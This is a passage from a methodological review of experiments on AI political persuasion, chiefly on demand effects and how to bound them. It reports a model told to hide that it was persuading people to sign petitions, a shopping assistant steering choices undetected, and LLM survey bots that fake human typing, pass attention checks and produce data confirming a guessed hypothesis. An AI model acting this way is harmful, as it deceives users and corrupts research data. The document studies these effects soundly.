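Because the researchers assigned the restriction at random, this is good evidence that the AI's lead depends on how much it can write in the time. But they changed length and speed together, so the result doesn't separate the two effects. Separating them would take two more arms, one with long, slow replies and one with short, instant ones. Asking a model for short replies may also change more than the word count. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) warns that texts rarely differ in persuasiveness alone, and that telling a model to write less can make its output less persuasive.

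The researchers matched the length of messages but not of conversations. The restricted AI averaged 6.4 turns and the coached debaters 4.7, or roughly 350 words per conversation compared with 280. The AI therefore wrote about a quarter more in total and got the same result.

Hackenburg and colleagues think that the number of checkable factual claims explains the AI's advantage. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and across 13 human and AI conditions the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. But nobody randomised the number of claims, and the coached debaters fit the explanation badly. Coaching raised their count by about 1.6 claims, or 54 per cent, to an implied four or five, yet they were as persuasive as the restricted AI. Perhaps they chose better claims, or people stop taking in new ones after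 the first few. A direct test would randomise the number of claims while keeping the length and speed of the replies fixed.

### Campaign advertisements as a benchmark

Advertisements are a more practical comparison for campaigns than world-champion debaters, because nearly all campaigns run them and few could hire debaters to talk to voters. In their 2025 experiments, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots and videos were about equally persuasive. On immigration, their chatbot matched a three-minute teacher video, which was a demanding benchmark because they had picked it for its strong results in earlier research. A second experiment, with 5,267 participants, used ordinary 30–60 second campaign advertisements on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The advertisements and the chatbot raised the share of people who agreed by almost exactly the same amount. On the five-point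 agreement scale, the advertisements did slightly better, by 0.059 points, or about 1.5 points on a 0–100 scale.

Less than a year later, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, reported that newer models had become more persuasive than advertisements. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants and seven models. The chatbots raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a 30–60 second advertisement.

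That is the only randomized comparison in the paper between a chatbot and an advertisement. The first experiment was also meant to include an advertisement against raising the minimum wage, but a technical fault meant participants saw a blank page. The researchers moved those people into the placebo group and took the advertisement's effect from the 2025 study. The second experiment had no advertisement arm.

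The effect borrowed from the 2025 study was 9.7 percentage points. The people in the two studies differed somewhat, so the researchers gave more weight to 2025 participants who resembled the new ones, which lowered the estimate to 5.9. The chatbots' effect was 13.6, so their lead is 3.9 points with the original estimate and 7.7 with the reweighted one. The size of the lead therefore depends heavily on the reweighting, which can only correct for traits both studies measured.

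The change on immigration probably came from more persuasive chatbots rather than a weaker advertisement. The chatbots' effect rose from about 13 points in the older study to 20 in the newer one, while the newer study's short advertisement had an effect of 13.5 points, about the same as the older study's three-minute video. Better models are one possible reason. The chatbots also had different instructions, and their median output per conversation rose from 258 words to 614, which matters if their persuasiveness depends on how much they write.

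Whether a chatbot appears more persuasive than advertising can easily depend on which advertisement the researchers pick. Suppose a campaign has four advertisements with effects of 3, 5, 8 and 12 points, and a chatbot has an effect of 9. The chatbot beats the average advertisement (7 points) but loses to the best one. Campaign professionals are poor at predicting which messages persuade, so a campaign that doesn't test its advertisements will air something close to the average. The right benchmark for that campaign is a randomly selected advertisement. For a campaign that tests them all and airs the winner, it is the best advertisement. Researchers who use only one advertisement per issue can't tell which of these benchmarks they have used.

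The immigration advertisement achieved two thirds of the chatbots' effect in a minute or less, while the chats ran to a median of seven turns. A campaign that can hold a voter's attention for only a minute would need to compare the advertisement with a one-minute chat, which neither study tested.

### Telling people that they face an AI

Participants' beliefs about who is writing can also differ between arms. Hackenburg and colleagues ran the 2026 experiments single-blind, so participants didn't learn whether their partner was a human or an AI. The researchers also didn't ask participants to guess, because most took part several times and the question could have affected their later conversations.

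People who aren't told they are talking to an AI can still guess, especially when a 300-word reply arrives in under a second. In a debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, as the magazine Reason reported, people facing an AI identified it correctly about three times in four. Those who thought their opponent was an AI also moved further towards its position. The belief may have made them easier to persuade, or people who had just changed their minds may have been more inclined to say their opponent was an AI.

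Randomising the label sets people's belief about their partner before the conversation, so it can show whether that belief affects persuasion. In *From People to Prompts* (2026), Geoff Tomaino and a colleague told some participants that they were chatting with an AI and others that they were chatting with another participant, while a language model wrote all the replies. They report that people who believed they faced an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, participants described an AI's position as fixed or programmed, so they presumably saw little point in trying to change it.

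In Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiment, by contrast, it made no difference whether the chatbot introduced itself as human or AI. The topics may explain the disagreement. One of Tomaino's was whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, while people may defend their views on immigration whoever challenges them. Or few participants may have believed the chatbots that claimed to be human, so both groups thought they were talking to a machine.

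This makes the result from the speed-limited arm harder to interpret, because participants rated the restricted AI 7.5 points more human-like than the unrestricted one on a 100-point scale. If people argue back more against a partner who seems human, some of the 4.2 points that the AI lost could be due to its seeming more human rather than to its shorter, slower messages. Chen and colleagues' null result suggests that this share is small. To test this directly, researchers could truthfully tell half the participants in every arm who their partner is.

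Simple AI labels seem to have little effect on how persuasive a chatbot is. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, support for a policy rose by 12.6 points after an unlabelled chat and by 13.1 after a labelled one, and the results ruled out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Inattention doesn't explain this, since 97.8 per cent of people remembered the label. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), with 2,610 participants, found that a basic AI label didn't change what people thought of the system. Stronger warnings that it tended to flatter users lowered their trust in it, but had little effect on whether its advice swayed them.

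Disclosing the chatbot's purpose is a different treatment from disclosing that it is a chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that telling people about the intent to persuade reduced persuasion. A label such as "this AI is trying to change your mind" discloses both, so researchers who test only that label can't attribute the result to the word "AI".

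## Demand characteristics and how they could inflate a result

A label that reads "this AI is trying to change your mind" also gives participants a good idea of what the study is about. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for cues like this, which tell participants what the researcher expects or hopes to find. A demand effect is the part of a measured effect caused by participants acting on those cues. If someone's view of a wealth tax hasn't changed, they may still move the slider up eight points because they think the researchers want the chatbot to work. The study would then count those eight points as persuasion.

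The idea of demand characteristics comes from Martin Orne, who studied hypnosis at Harvard Medical School. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, counted among these cues the rumours about a study, the way researchers recruit for it, the experimenter's manner and the laboratory itself. He thought researchers often overlooked the cues in their own procedure. When they give a test twice with a treatment in between, he wrote, "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected". Most AI persuasion studies also test participants before and after a treatment.

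### Orne's demonstrations

Orne asked some casual acquaintances for a favour and asked other people to take part in an experiment. When they agreed, he told both groups to do five push-ups. Those doing a favour tended to ask "Why?", while those in the experiment typically asked "Where?"

Martin Orne was looking for a task so pointless that people would refuse it, to test whether hypnosis gives more control over people than an ordinary request. His team gave participants about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each needing 224 additions, took away their watches and told them to keep working. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. The team then told participants to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they still tended to carry on for hours. When asked afterwards, they explained the task as an endurance test or something similar.

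These trials were informal, with three or four people in each group, and they show obedience rather than false answers. A later experiment by Orne and Karl Scheibe is closer to the problem in persuasion research. Other researchers had found that people who spent hours cut off from sight and sound did worse on various tests. Orne and Scheibe put people in a well-lit room for four hours with ice water and a sandwich, so there was no deprivation. They gave one group a red "panic button". They gave the other ten people no button and told them they were controls. The groups differed in the direction that deprivation would predict on 13 of 14 measures, and six of those differences were significant at a lenient 10 per cent threshold. The groups were small and the outcomes weren't political opinions, but the cues alone had produced something that looked like a treatment effect.

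### From a cue to a changed answer

A demand effect needs four things to happen in the same person. The participant has to notice a cue, infer the hypothesis from it, want to help the researcher (or to resist), and be able to adjust the answer. The last is trivial with a slider, so the argument is mostly about the other three. Across a whole group,

demand effect = (share who comply × points they add) − (share who resist × points they take off)

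*Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article* (Corneille and Lush, 2023) offers a modern version of this chain. In its framework, participants may guess the hypothesis correctly, guess it wrongly, or have no idea. Those who have a guess may comply with it or react against it. A helpful participant with the wrong guess can therefore distort the result. For instance, someone who thinks the study tests whether people can stand up to an AI will try to help by refusing to change their mind.

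Their framework also covers how people produce the expected answer. Some fake it, and some deliberately imagine themselves into the expected experience. Others do this without realising it, which Corneille and Lush call phenomenological control. In an old experiment they describe, participants were given distilled water and asked whether it contained salt. About 30 per cent later said they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted salt.

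Something similar could happen with opinions. A participant who senses that the study is about changing minds might read the chatbot's messages generously, look for reasons to agree, and so come to agree. Their change in attitude would be real, but a voter who meets the same chatbot on a campaign website has no researcher to help and may read its messages less generously. This is a conjecture, because the evidence Corneille and Lush give for unconscious compliance mostly concerns bodily sensations, such as the taste of salt, and opinions on issues such as rail nationalisation may work differently.

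### Other reasons for a misleading answer

Several other biases look like demand effects but have different causes. Suppose a chatbot has just argued for a higher minimum wage.

| Bias | What the participant does | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demand effect | Thinks the researchers hope the chatbot worked, and adds 10 points | Usually a larger effect |
| Social desirability | Still opposes the rise but hides it, because opposing it sounds heartless | No change if both groups do it equally |
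| Acquiescence | Agrees with any statement, including "This policy would be a bad idea" | Little change if some questions are reversed |
| Inattention | Skims the chat and leaves the slider anywhere | A smaller effect |
| Wish to appear consistent | Has changed her mind but repeats her first answer | A smaller effect |
| Placebo expectancy | Has heard that AI is superhumanly persuasive, expects to change his mind, and does | A larger effect, from a real change |

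Social desirability is the easiest to confuse with demand, since in both cases people adjust their answers to suit an audience. But people influenced by social desirability want to look good, while those responding to demand want the study to succeed. An experiment by Nichols and Maner, which Corneille and Lush describe, suggests that these are different people. The researchers told participants a hypothesis at the start, and those who scored higher on a measure of social desirability were less likely to behave as the hypothesis predicted.

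The line between demand and placebo expectancy is less clear. Corneille and Lush count any expectation that matches the hypothesis as demand, whether or not participants think the researcher shares it. Separating the two helps in persuasion studies, because people who use chatbots at home may also expect them to be persuasive but have no experimenter to please.

### How exposed AI persuasion studies are

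Demand effects are a worry because the AI argues openly for one side, the survey asks the same question before and after, and the researchers pay the participants. Participants therefore know which way their answers could move, know that the researchers are looking for movement, and have a reason to please them.

Participants can easily tell that the chatbot is meant to persuade them, but the result the researchers hope for is much less clear. Those who have read about the dangers of AI may guess that the researchers want to see them resist. Some people also dislike being steered by anyone. This dislike may partly explain why telling people about the intent to persuade reduced persuasion in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, though they may simply have examined the arguments more carefully. Orne suspected that the most powerful cues convey the purpose "effectively but not obviously",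 and nine minutes of one-sided argument is a very obvious cue. He thought that people who become fully aware of what the experimenter expects tend to try so hard to be honest that they can bias the result the other way.

Payment is the weakest part of the case for demand effects. Someone who depends on survey income may worry that an unhelpful answer will lose them future work, but they are paid the same whichever way they move the slider. Corneille and Lush treat payment mainly as a reason to do a decent job, which has nothing to do with the hypothesis. Experience could matter more than money, since someone who has taken part in twenty persuasion studies will probably recognise another one.

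Asking the question twice is the one premise that researchers have tested at scale.

### What asking twice does to an effect

Political scientists long avoided asking the same question before and after a treatment because they feared it would distort the result. In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) ran six studies comparing designs that repeat the question with the usual design, which asks it only after the treatment. The designs tended to give the same results, and repeating the question made the estimates much more precise. To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a study needs about 1,000 people if it asks the question once, but between 200 and 600 if it repeats it.

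*Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports that 83 peer-reviewed studies cited this work within four years to justify asking participants more than once.

A much larger test then found a bias in the opposite direction from the one that demand would produce. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six classic experiments on 13,163 Americans across three samples and randomised whether people answered the question once or twice. Repeating the question shrank the effects by 20 per cent on average (95 per cent interval about 12 to 29 per cent). Moving the two questions further apart within the survey did not reduce this bias. The number of surveys people usually took did not matter much either, although the typical participant from Prolific took at least thirty a month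 and the typical member of AmeriSpeak (a panel that recruits people at random) took two.

The wish to appear consistent is a plausible cause of the shrinkage. In the experiments where people answered an identical question twice, the shrinkage was 54 per cent among those who correctly reported whether their answer had changed, and 2 per cent among those who got it wrong. This fits the explanation, because people who don't remember their first answer would find it hard to match it deliberately. But Jordan and colleagues warn that this comparison is not randomised. The treatment made people more likely to misjudge whether their answer had changed, so grouping them by whether they judged correctly could create the same pattern.

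If the 20 per cent shrinkage carries over to AI conversations, a study that asks twice and finds an effect of 9 points would have found about 11 by asking once. The gain in precision may then be too small to make up for the bias. In the earlier example with 1,000 people in each group, asking twice cuts the standard error from about 1.2 points to about 0.5. If the true effect is 2 points, the shrinkage is only 0.4, so asking twice is clearly better. If the true effect is 11 points, the shrinkage is 2.2, and the estimate from asking twice will usually be further from the truth. The two methods do about equally well when the true effect is about 5 points, which is smaller than most of the effects that AI conversations have produced.

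None of this rules out demand effects in AI studies. The 20 per cent is a net figure, so consistency could have shrunk the effect by 25 per cent while demand inflated it by 5 per cent. The comparison also can't detect demand that comes from the treatment itself, because people who answer only once see the same treatment. Most of the treatments were a sentence or two of information, or a change of wording, which reveal far less about a study's purpose than a chatbot that argues back.

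### Why a neutral chat doesn't remove demand

A placebo chat about dogs gives participants no cue about which opinion the researchers want to shift. When they answer the minimum wage question again, they may suspect that the researchers expect some change, but they can't tell in which direction. If some try to be helpful, their answers will move in both directions and the changes will roughly cancel out. In the persuasion group, the helpful participants all know which direction to move, so subtracting the control group's average leaves the demand effect in the result.

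Drug trials have a milder version of this problem. Patients on an ordinary placebo have no side effects, so they can work out that they aren't getting the antidepressant. Corneille and Lush cite a finding that the drug's advantage may become negligible when the placebo produces side effects too. A persuasion study can't use a similarly matched control, because a control chat that pointed just as clearly towards the target opinion would itself be persuasive.

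Demand effects are less of a problem when a study compares two persuaders. If an AI and a human debater argue equally openly for the same policy, their participants get much the same cue, so subtracting one result from the other removes most of the demand effect. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over debaters is therefore less vulnerable to demand effects than its 13.9-point effect over a neutral chat. The lead could still be biased if people are more willing to oblige one kind of partner than the other.

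### Two points of compliance in a nine-point effect

Suppose 100 people talk with the chatbot, 100 have a neutral chat, and the persuasion group ends 9 points higher. In the persuasion group, 60 people guess that the researchers hope to see them move. Of these, 25 add 10 points to be helpful, 5 take off 10 points because they resent being pushed, and the other 30 answer honestly. The demand effect is

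(0.25 × 10) − (0.05 × 10) = 2 points

so the arguments moved people by only 7. The study would report 9, however many people it recruited.

The error could also go the other way with the same 60 people guessing the hypothesis. If 5 had helped and 25 had resisted, the demand effect would be −2 and the arguments would have moved people by 11. The number of participants who guessed the hypothesis therefore doesn't show the size or direction of the error. Measuring those requires experiments that vary the cues on purpose.

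Demand is a less convincing explanation for the whole 9 points. If nobody resisted, 25 compliers would each have to add 36 points, more than a third of the scale. If compliers added only 10 points each, 90 of the 100 participants would have to comply. Demand could much more easily explain a one-point gap between two conditions, since ten more compliers in one of them, adding 10 points each, would be enough.

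### When the participant is a language model

Some participants in online studies may not be people. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that completes surveys by itself, using OpenAI's o4-mini model. It works from a general prompt of about 500 words and an invented person's age, income and education, and it keeps a record of its answers so that later ones are consistent with earlier ones. It imitates human reading times and mouse movements, and types its replies letter by letter with plausible typos. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. When a question asked humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the program typed 17 every time.

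Westwood also reports that the program can infer a researcher's hypothesis and produce data that confirm it. That would be a demand effect without a human participant. Persuasion studies would be vulnerable to it because a chatbot arguing for one side makes the hypothesis easy to infer.

Whether such programs take part in real studies is disputed. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that completing a survey from a link is much easier than maintaining an account on a platform that checks devices and tracks behaviour over time, which Westwood did not test. They also object that he withheld his code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a newer study, also co-written by Prolific employees, which found that chatbots were not yet doing so. Natalia Pinzón,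 an outside researcher who praised that study, thought the broader challenge was coordinated fraud by humans, some of whom use language models to write their answers. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34 per cent of a Prolific sample admitted to using AI for open-ended questions.

A few automated participants could push a result either way. Suppose the effect on humans is 9 points and 5 per cent of the sample is automated. If those programs infer the hypothesis and move 30 points after a persuasive chat but not after a neutral one, the measured effect is 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 30 = 10.05 points. If they keep their first answers to stay in character, it is 8.55. Blocking pasted text wouldn't stop a program that types letter by letter, and a language model can handle several turns of conversation. Recruiting from an invitation-only panel such as AmeriSpeak gives better protection, although a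 genuine member could still use a chatbot to answer the survey.

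## Ways to detect and bound demand effects

A participant who moves a slider to please the researchers produces the same data as one the chatbot persuaded. To tell them apart, researchers can change what participants think the study is for, ask about something else, ask again later, or require participants to give something up to back their answer. Researchers developed most of these methods for short surveys and economic games, and some work less well when a chatbot openly argues a side.

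### Telling participants the hypothesis

The most direct test is to tell a random half of the participants what the researchers expect to find. If people want to help, the effect should be larger among those who know how to. The test compares two effects:

change due to telling = (treatment − control, among people told) − (treatment − control, among people not told)

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, applied it to five political science designs, with more than 12,000 respondents across five surveys. In one design, people read about a white supremacist group's planned rally, and some versions stressed free speech. In another, they chose between news stories from outlets that favoured or opposed their party. In the other three, they answered questions about a military strike on a country that was or wasn't a democracy, a welfare claimant who was unlucky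 or lazy, and a job applicant with a stereotypically white or African American name.

The researchers gave some respondents a hint about the hypothesis and told others outright what it was. In another version, they told some people that the expected effect was positive and others that it was negative, with a plausible reason for each. None of this made the effects larger. In the one borderline result, people who knew the hypothesis confirmed it less, and that result didn't replicate.

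The researchers then offered some people a 25-cent bonus if their answers supported the theory. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks, the bonus raised the effect by 14 percentage points in the military strike experiment and by about 5 in the welfare experiment. It made no difference in samples from the survey company Qualtrics. So the MTurk workers could produce a demand effect when paid to, but they didn't do so without the bonus.

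A weakness of the test is that many respondents missed the message. Stating the hypothesis plainly raised the share who could later pick it from a list by only 14 points in the rally experiment and 19 in the news experiment. Suppose the statement makes 15 in 100 people newly aware of the hypothesis, and each of them adds 10 points to be helpful. The measured effect then rises by only 1.5 points, which is easy to miss. The blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses this objection and attributes it to a researcher named Sood. Mummolo and Peterson accept that many respondents were inattentive but find this reassuring, since people who forget the hypothesis within minutes can't do much to confirm it. That argument is reasonable for their surveys, but much less reassuring for a study in which people spend nine minutes replying to a chatbot.

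Some participants may also have guessed the hypothesis on their own, which would have inflated the effects whether or not the researchers revealed it. To check, Mummolo and Peterson compared people who had guessed one experiment's hypothesis with those who hadn't. The next experiment's effect was 6 points larger among the guessers, on a 0–100 scale, with a standard error of 4. Guessers made up 38 per cent of the sample, so if demand caused the whole gap, it would inflate the average effect by 0.38 × 6, or about 2 points. Mummolo and Peterson put the figure at two to three points and treat it as a conservative estimate, but the 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from about −2 to 14 points, which allows an inflation of up to 5 points. Guessing one hypothesis also poorly predicted guessing the next, so the comparison may have missed many people who guessed the second one.

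*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) repeated the test with 2,254 people from Prolific, which also supplies participants for many AI persuasion studies. Participants played a dictator game (deciding how much of a sum of money to give away), judged a moral dilemma, or did an exercise meant to change their attitudes towards a group. Those who were told the hypothesis had different beliefs about what the study was testing, but they didn't act or answer differently. The attitude exercise is the closest to persuasion. If the experiments were equally large and split evenly, a simple comparison in each has a confidence interval of about 0.14 standard deviations either way. On an opinion slider with a standard deviation of 26, that is nearly 4 points, so a null result of this kind can't rule out that demand accounts for 2 points of a 9-point effect.

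### Bounding the effect with deliberate cues

A null result shows that extra cues made no detectable difference, but not how large the demand effect could already have been. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019) bound the effect by telling some participants that the researchers expect a higher response and others that they expect a lower one. If such an explicit statement moves people by only 2 points, the subtler cues in an ordinary study probably move them by less.

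Take the earlier example, in which the persuasion group ends at 61 and the group with no task at 50. Suppose the researchers add versions of both conditions in which they tell people to expect higher or lower ratings, and these cues move each average by 2 points:

| | "We expect lower ratings" | No cue | "We expect higher ratings" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasive chat | 59 | 61 | 63 |
| No task | 48 | 50 | 52 |

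The smallest effect consistent with these figures pairs the low persuasion average with the high control average, and the largest does the reverse:

lower bound = 59 − 52 = 7

upper bound = 63 − 48 = 15

The ordinary estimate is 11, so demand could account for at most 4 points of it. Each bound still has sampling error, and de Quidt and colleagues show how to widen the range to allow for that.

The method needs two assumptions. On average, people must not do the opposite of what the cue asks (monotonicity), and the answer they would give with no wish to please must lie between the two cued answers (bounding). Researchers can check monotonicity. When de Quidt and colleagues had people play a game twice, with a strong cue the second time, about 65 per cent moved in the requested direction, 30 per cent didn't move, and 5 per cent moved the other way. Researchers can't check bounding directly,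 because they never observe the answer people would give without a wish to please.

Across seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants and eleven tasks, mostly economic games, the researchers used cues of two strengths. In the weak cues, they told participants that they expected people who saw these instructions to give, invest or work more (or less) than they normally would. Because "these instructions" included the cue itself, the statement was true for both the upward and downward cues. The strong cues began "You will do us a favor if". Responses to the upward and downward cues differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations for the weak version and 0.6 for the strong one.

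In one task, people alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, with or without pay for their score. The effect of pay was between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations with weak cues, and between 0.23 and 1.21 with strong cues. The second range is much wider but still above zero.

Opinions may not respond to cues as behaviour in games does, but the averages give a sense of scale. On a slider with a standard deviation of 26, a gap of 0.13 is 3.4 points. If both groups responded that much, a 9-point persuasive effect would lie between 5.6 and 12.4. A gap of 0.6 is 15.6 points, and the range would run from −6.6 to 24.6, which includes zero. De Quidt and colleagues recommend a cue only slightly stronger than those already in the study, because anything stronger widens the range for no benefit.

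An overt chatbot makes that hard, because it is itself a strong cue. De Quidt and colleagues model a participant who combines two signals about what the researchers want, one from the study itself and one from the added statement. Call the strength of each signal *s* and *c*, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (certain). If the study points upwards and the statement points downwards, the participant's belief is

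belief = (s − c) / (1 − s × c)

where +1 means certainty that the researchers want higher ratings and −1 certainty that they want lower ones. Suppose ten minutes of argument gives a signal of 0.8 and the added statement only 0.3. The belief is then 0.5 / 0.76, or about 0.66, so people who read "we expect lower ratings" still think that the researchers probably want higher ones.

The bounds can then exclude the true effect. Suppose people who are certain of what the researchers want shift their answers by 5 points, so a belief of 0.8 adds 4 points. The arguments alone would bring the persuasion group to 57, and demand raises it to 61, so the true effect is 7 and the measured effect is 11. With the downward statement, the persuasion group still ends at 60.3, while the upward statement brings the control group to 51.5. The lower bound is the difference, 8.8, which is higher than the true effect.

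Researchers who tell participants what result they expect could check whether the statement worked by asking participants afterwards what they thought the researchers expected. If the persuasion group read that the AI was not expected to change their minds, but most of them still say that it was, the statement was too weak.

In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested how far an ill-intentioned researcher could distort results. For four classic results from behavioural economics, they gave the two groups being compared strong cues in opposite directions. Participants in laboratory, Prolific and MTurk samples responded very little, and none of the results disappeared or reversed. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), also concludes that the likely impact is limited and that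 good design is normally enough to deal with it. These findings make it unlikely that demand effects have made an ineffective chatbot look persuasive, but they are weaker evidence against a smaller bias, such as one that raises a true effect of 7 points to a measured 9.

### Asking participants what the study was about

Many studies end by asking participants what they think the researchers were testing. The question is easy to add, and it is useful when few participants guess correctly, because people can't deliberately confirm a hypothesis they haven't identified. It is less useful in a study with an overtly persuasive chatbot, where most participants will probably have a good idea of what is being tested.

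When a study asks participants to guess its hypothesis, the format of the question affects how many get it right. Mummolo and Peterson gave people a list of six or seven possible hypotheses, and 33 per cent of those who had no extra information chose correctly. But picking at random would be right about 15 per cent of the time, so perhaps only a fifth actually knew. An open question avoids lucky guesses, but researchers then have to decide whether a vague answer like "something about AI and politics" counts as correct.

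Even a correct guess doesn't show that a participant acted on it, as with the 30 people in the earlier example who guessed the hypothesis and still answered honestly. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which a GPT-4 shopping assistant steered people towards one of two products. About 61 per cent noticed the steering, and reversing its direction would have changed the choice of about 36 per cent of all participants. The steering worked on both groups, but somewhat better on those who didn't notice it, which is the opposite of what you would expect if people noticed and then played along.

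This is only suggestive, because noticing that a shopping assistant favours one product isn't the same as knowing what the researchers want. The purchases were also hypothetical, and the size of the effect is out of date. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.2 per cent of people in the active persuasion condition chose a sponsored product, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance.

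Comparing people who guessed the study's purpose with people who didn't is an unreliable way to detect demand effects. Suppose there is no demand at all, and half the participants read carefully while the other half skim. The careful readers guess the purpose and move 12 points because they took in the arguments. The skimmers don't guess it and move 4. The 8-point gap comes entirely from attention, though it looks like a demand effect. Excluding everyone who guessed would be worse, because the estimated effect would be 4 points when the true average is 8. Mummolo and Peterson avoided this problem by taking the guess from one experiment and measuring the effect in a later one, in which participants were randomised again.

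The pattern of results is sometimes more informative than what participants say about a study's purpose. For *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans and encouraged most of them to follow certain video creators for about five months around the 2024 election. Some followed progressive creators, and a placebo group followed creators who almost never mentioned politics. Every two weeks, some participants could earn $20 for answering a quiz about the creators' non-political content, so the payments didn't reward political learning. Participants answered repeated surveys about politics, so they had plenty of time to guess that the study was political. But those paid through the quizzes to follow non-political creators became more conservative, and nothing in cooking or comedy videos suggests that the researchers want that. Chmel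 and colleagues think these participants spent more time on social media when right-leaning content was doing well there.

### Outcomes the argument should not move

Another check is to measure an outcome that the argument gives no reason to change, but that a participant trying to help the researcher might change anyway. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, recommend this kind of placebo test for a different problem. When a survey describes a country as a democracy, people also become more likely to think that it is in Europe, so an apparent effect of democracy may be an effect of location. Asking people where they think the country is exposes the problem, because the survey's description can't affect the country's actual location.

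The same logic applies to demand effects, but researchers need to choose the outcome carefully. Suppose a chatbot argues for a higher minimum wage. Asking whether participants like jazz would catch people who push every slider upwards, but not people trying to confirm the hypothesis, who have no reason to change their answer about jazz. A question about rent control is better, because a participant who thinks the researchers want to see a shift to the left might change that answer too. But so might someone whom the chatbot really persuaded that the government should do more for people on low incomes.

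Say support for the minimum wage rises by 9 points and support for rent control by 2. If the arguments have no bearing on rent control and people are equally eager to please on both questions, the demand effect is 2 points and the arguments account for the other 7. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly. People who want to help will probably concentrate on the policy the chatbot argued for, so the demand effect could be larger than 2 points. If some of the rent control shift was real persuasion, the demand effect could be smaller.

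Finding no movement on the unrelated question also doesn't rule out a small amount of general compliance. With 1,000 people in each group and no adjustment for first answers, the interval around a difference of zero is about 2.3 points either way, so general compliance could still have shifted answers by 2 points. The check works best for ruling out crude explanations, such as people agreeing with whatever comes after a pleasant chat, but it can't detect compliance aimed only at the opinion under study.

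### Follow-up surveys disguised as separate studies

For experiments that give people information, the economists Ingar Haaland, Christopher Roth and Johannes Wohlfart recommend inviting the same participants to a later survey that looks unrelated. It has a different title and layout, and the question of interest is one of many. Participants who don't connect the two surveys no longer have a reason to give the answer they think the researchers behind the first one wanted.

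An AI persuasion study might disguise its follow-up as a general survey of opinions on twenty policies, one of which the chatbot had supported a week earlier. The questions need to be disguised too, because someone who sees the same three about rail nationalisation, in the same order and on the same sliders, will probably remember where they come from. An invitation on a recruitment platform can also reveal the connection if it shows the same researcher's name. If the researchers mislead people about who is running the survey, they need ethical approval and should explain the deception afterwards.

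If the effect is 9 points on the day of the study and 5 in a disguised survey a week later, the 4-point drop could come from demand or ordinary forgetting. Researchers can separate the two by randomising who gets a disguised follow-up and who gets an open one. Suppose that after a week the effect is 6 points in the open survey and 5 in the disguised one. Both groups have had the same time to forget, so recognising the study accounts for about 1 point of the drop and forgetting for most of the rest.

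A simpler precaution is to ask some people for their opinion only at the end. Mummolo and Peterson cite a study in which James Druckman and Thomas Leeper held back a key question until the last of several surveys, so that participants wouldn't feel obliged to keep their opinions stable. An AI study could do the same with a random half of its participants, but it would have no immediate effect to compare for that half.

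### Petitions and donations

Participants can easily move a slider to please the researchers, but giving away money or personal details is harder. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore measured whether people would sign real petitions, in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults.

The petitions covered causes such as electoral reform, child poverty and the welfare of pigs. A model tried to persuade each participant in the treatment group to sign, and was instructed not to reveal that it was doing so. The control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. Afterwards, anyone willing to sign could go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they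 completed every step. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

These figures are hard to explain if participants mainly wanted to please the researchers. Participants could raise their support for the petition on a seven-point scale without giving anything up, but it rose by only 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment. The standard deviation of a yes/no outcome can't exceed 50 percentage points, so the 19.7-point effect is at least 0.39 standard deviations. People looking for the easiest way to help would presumably have moved the scale more and not shared their email addresses.

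But demand effects can influence behaviour too. The chatbot asked for a signature, not for a higher rating, so someone who finds it hard to refuse a request would sign without changing their opinion. De Quidt and colleagues found some evidence of this in a dictator game, where participants decided how much real money to give away. It was one of the tasks in which strong cues had the largest effect.

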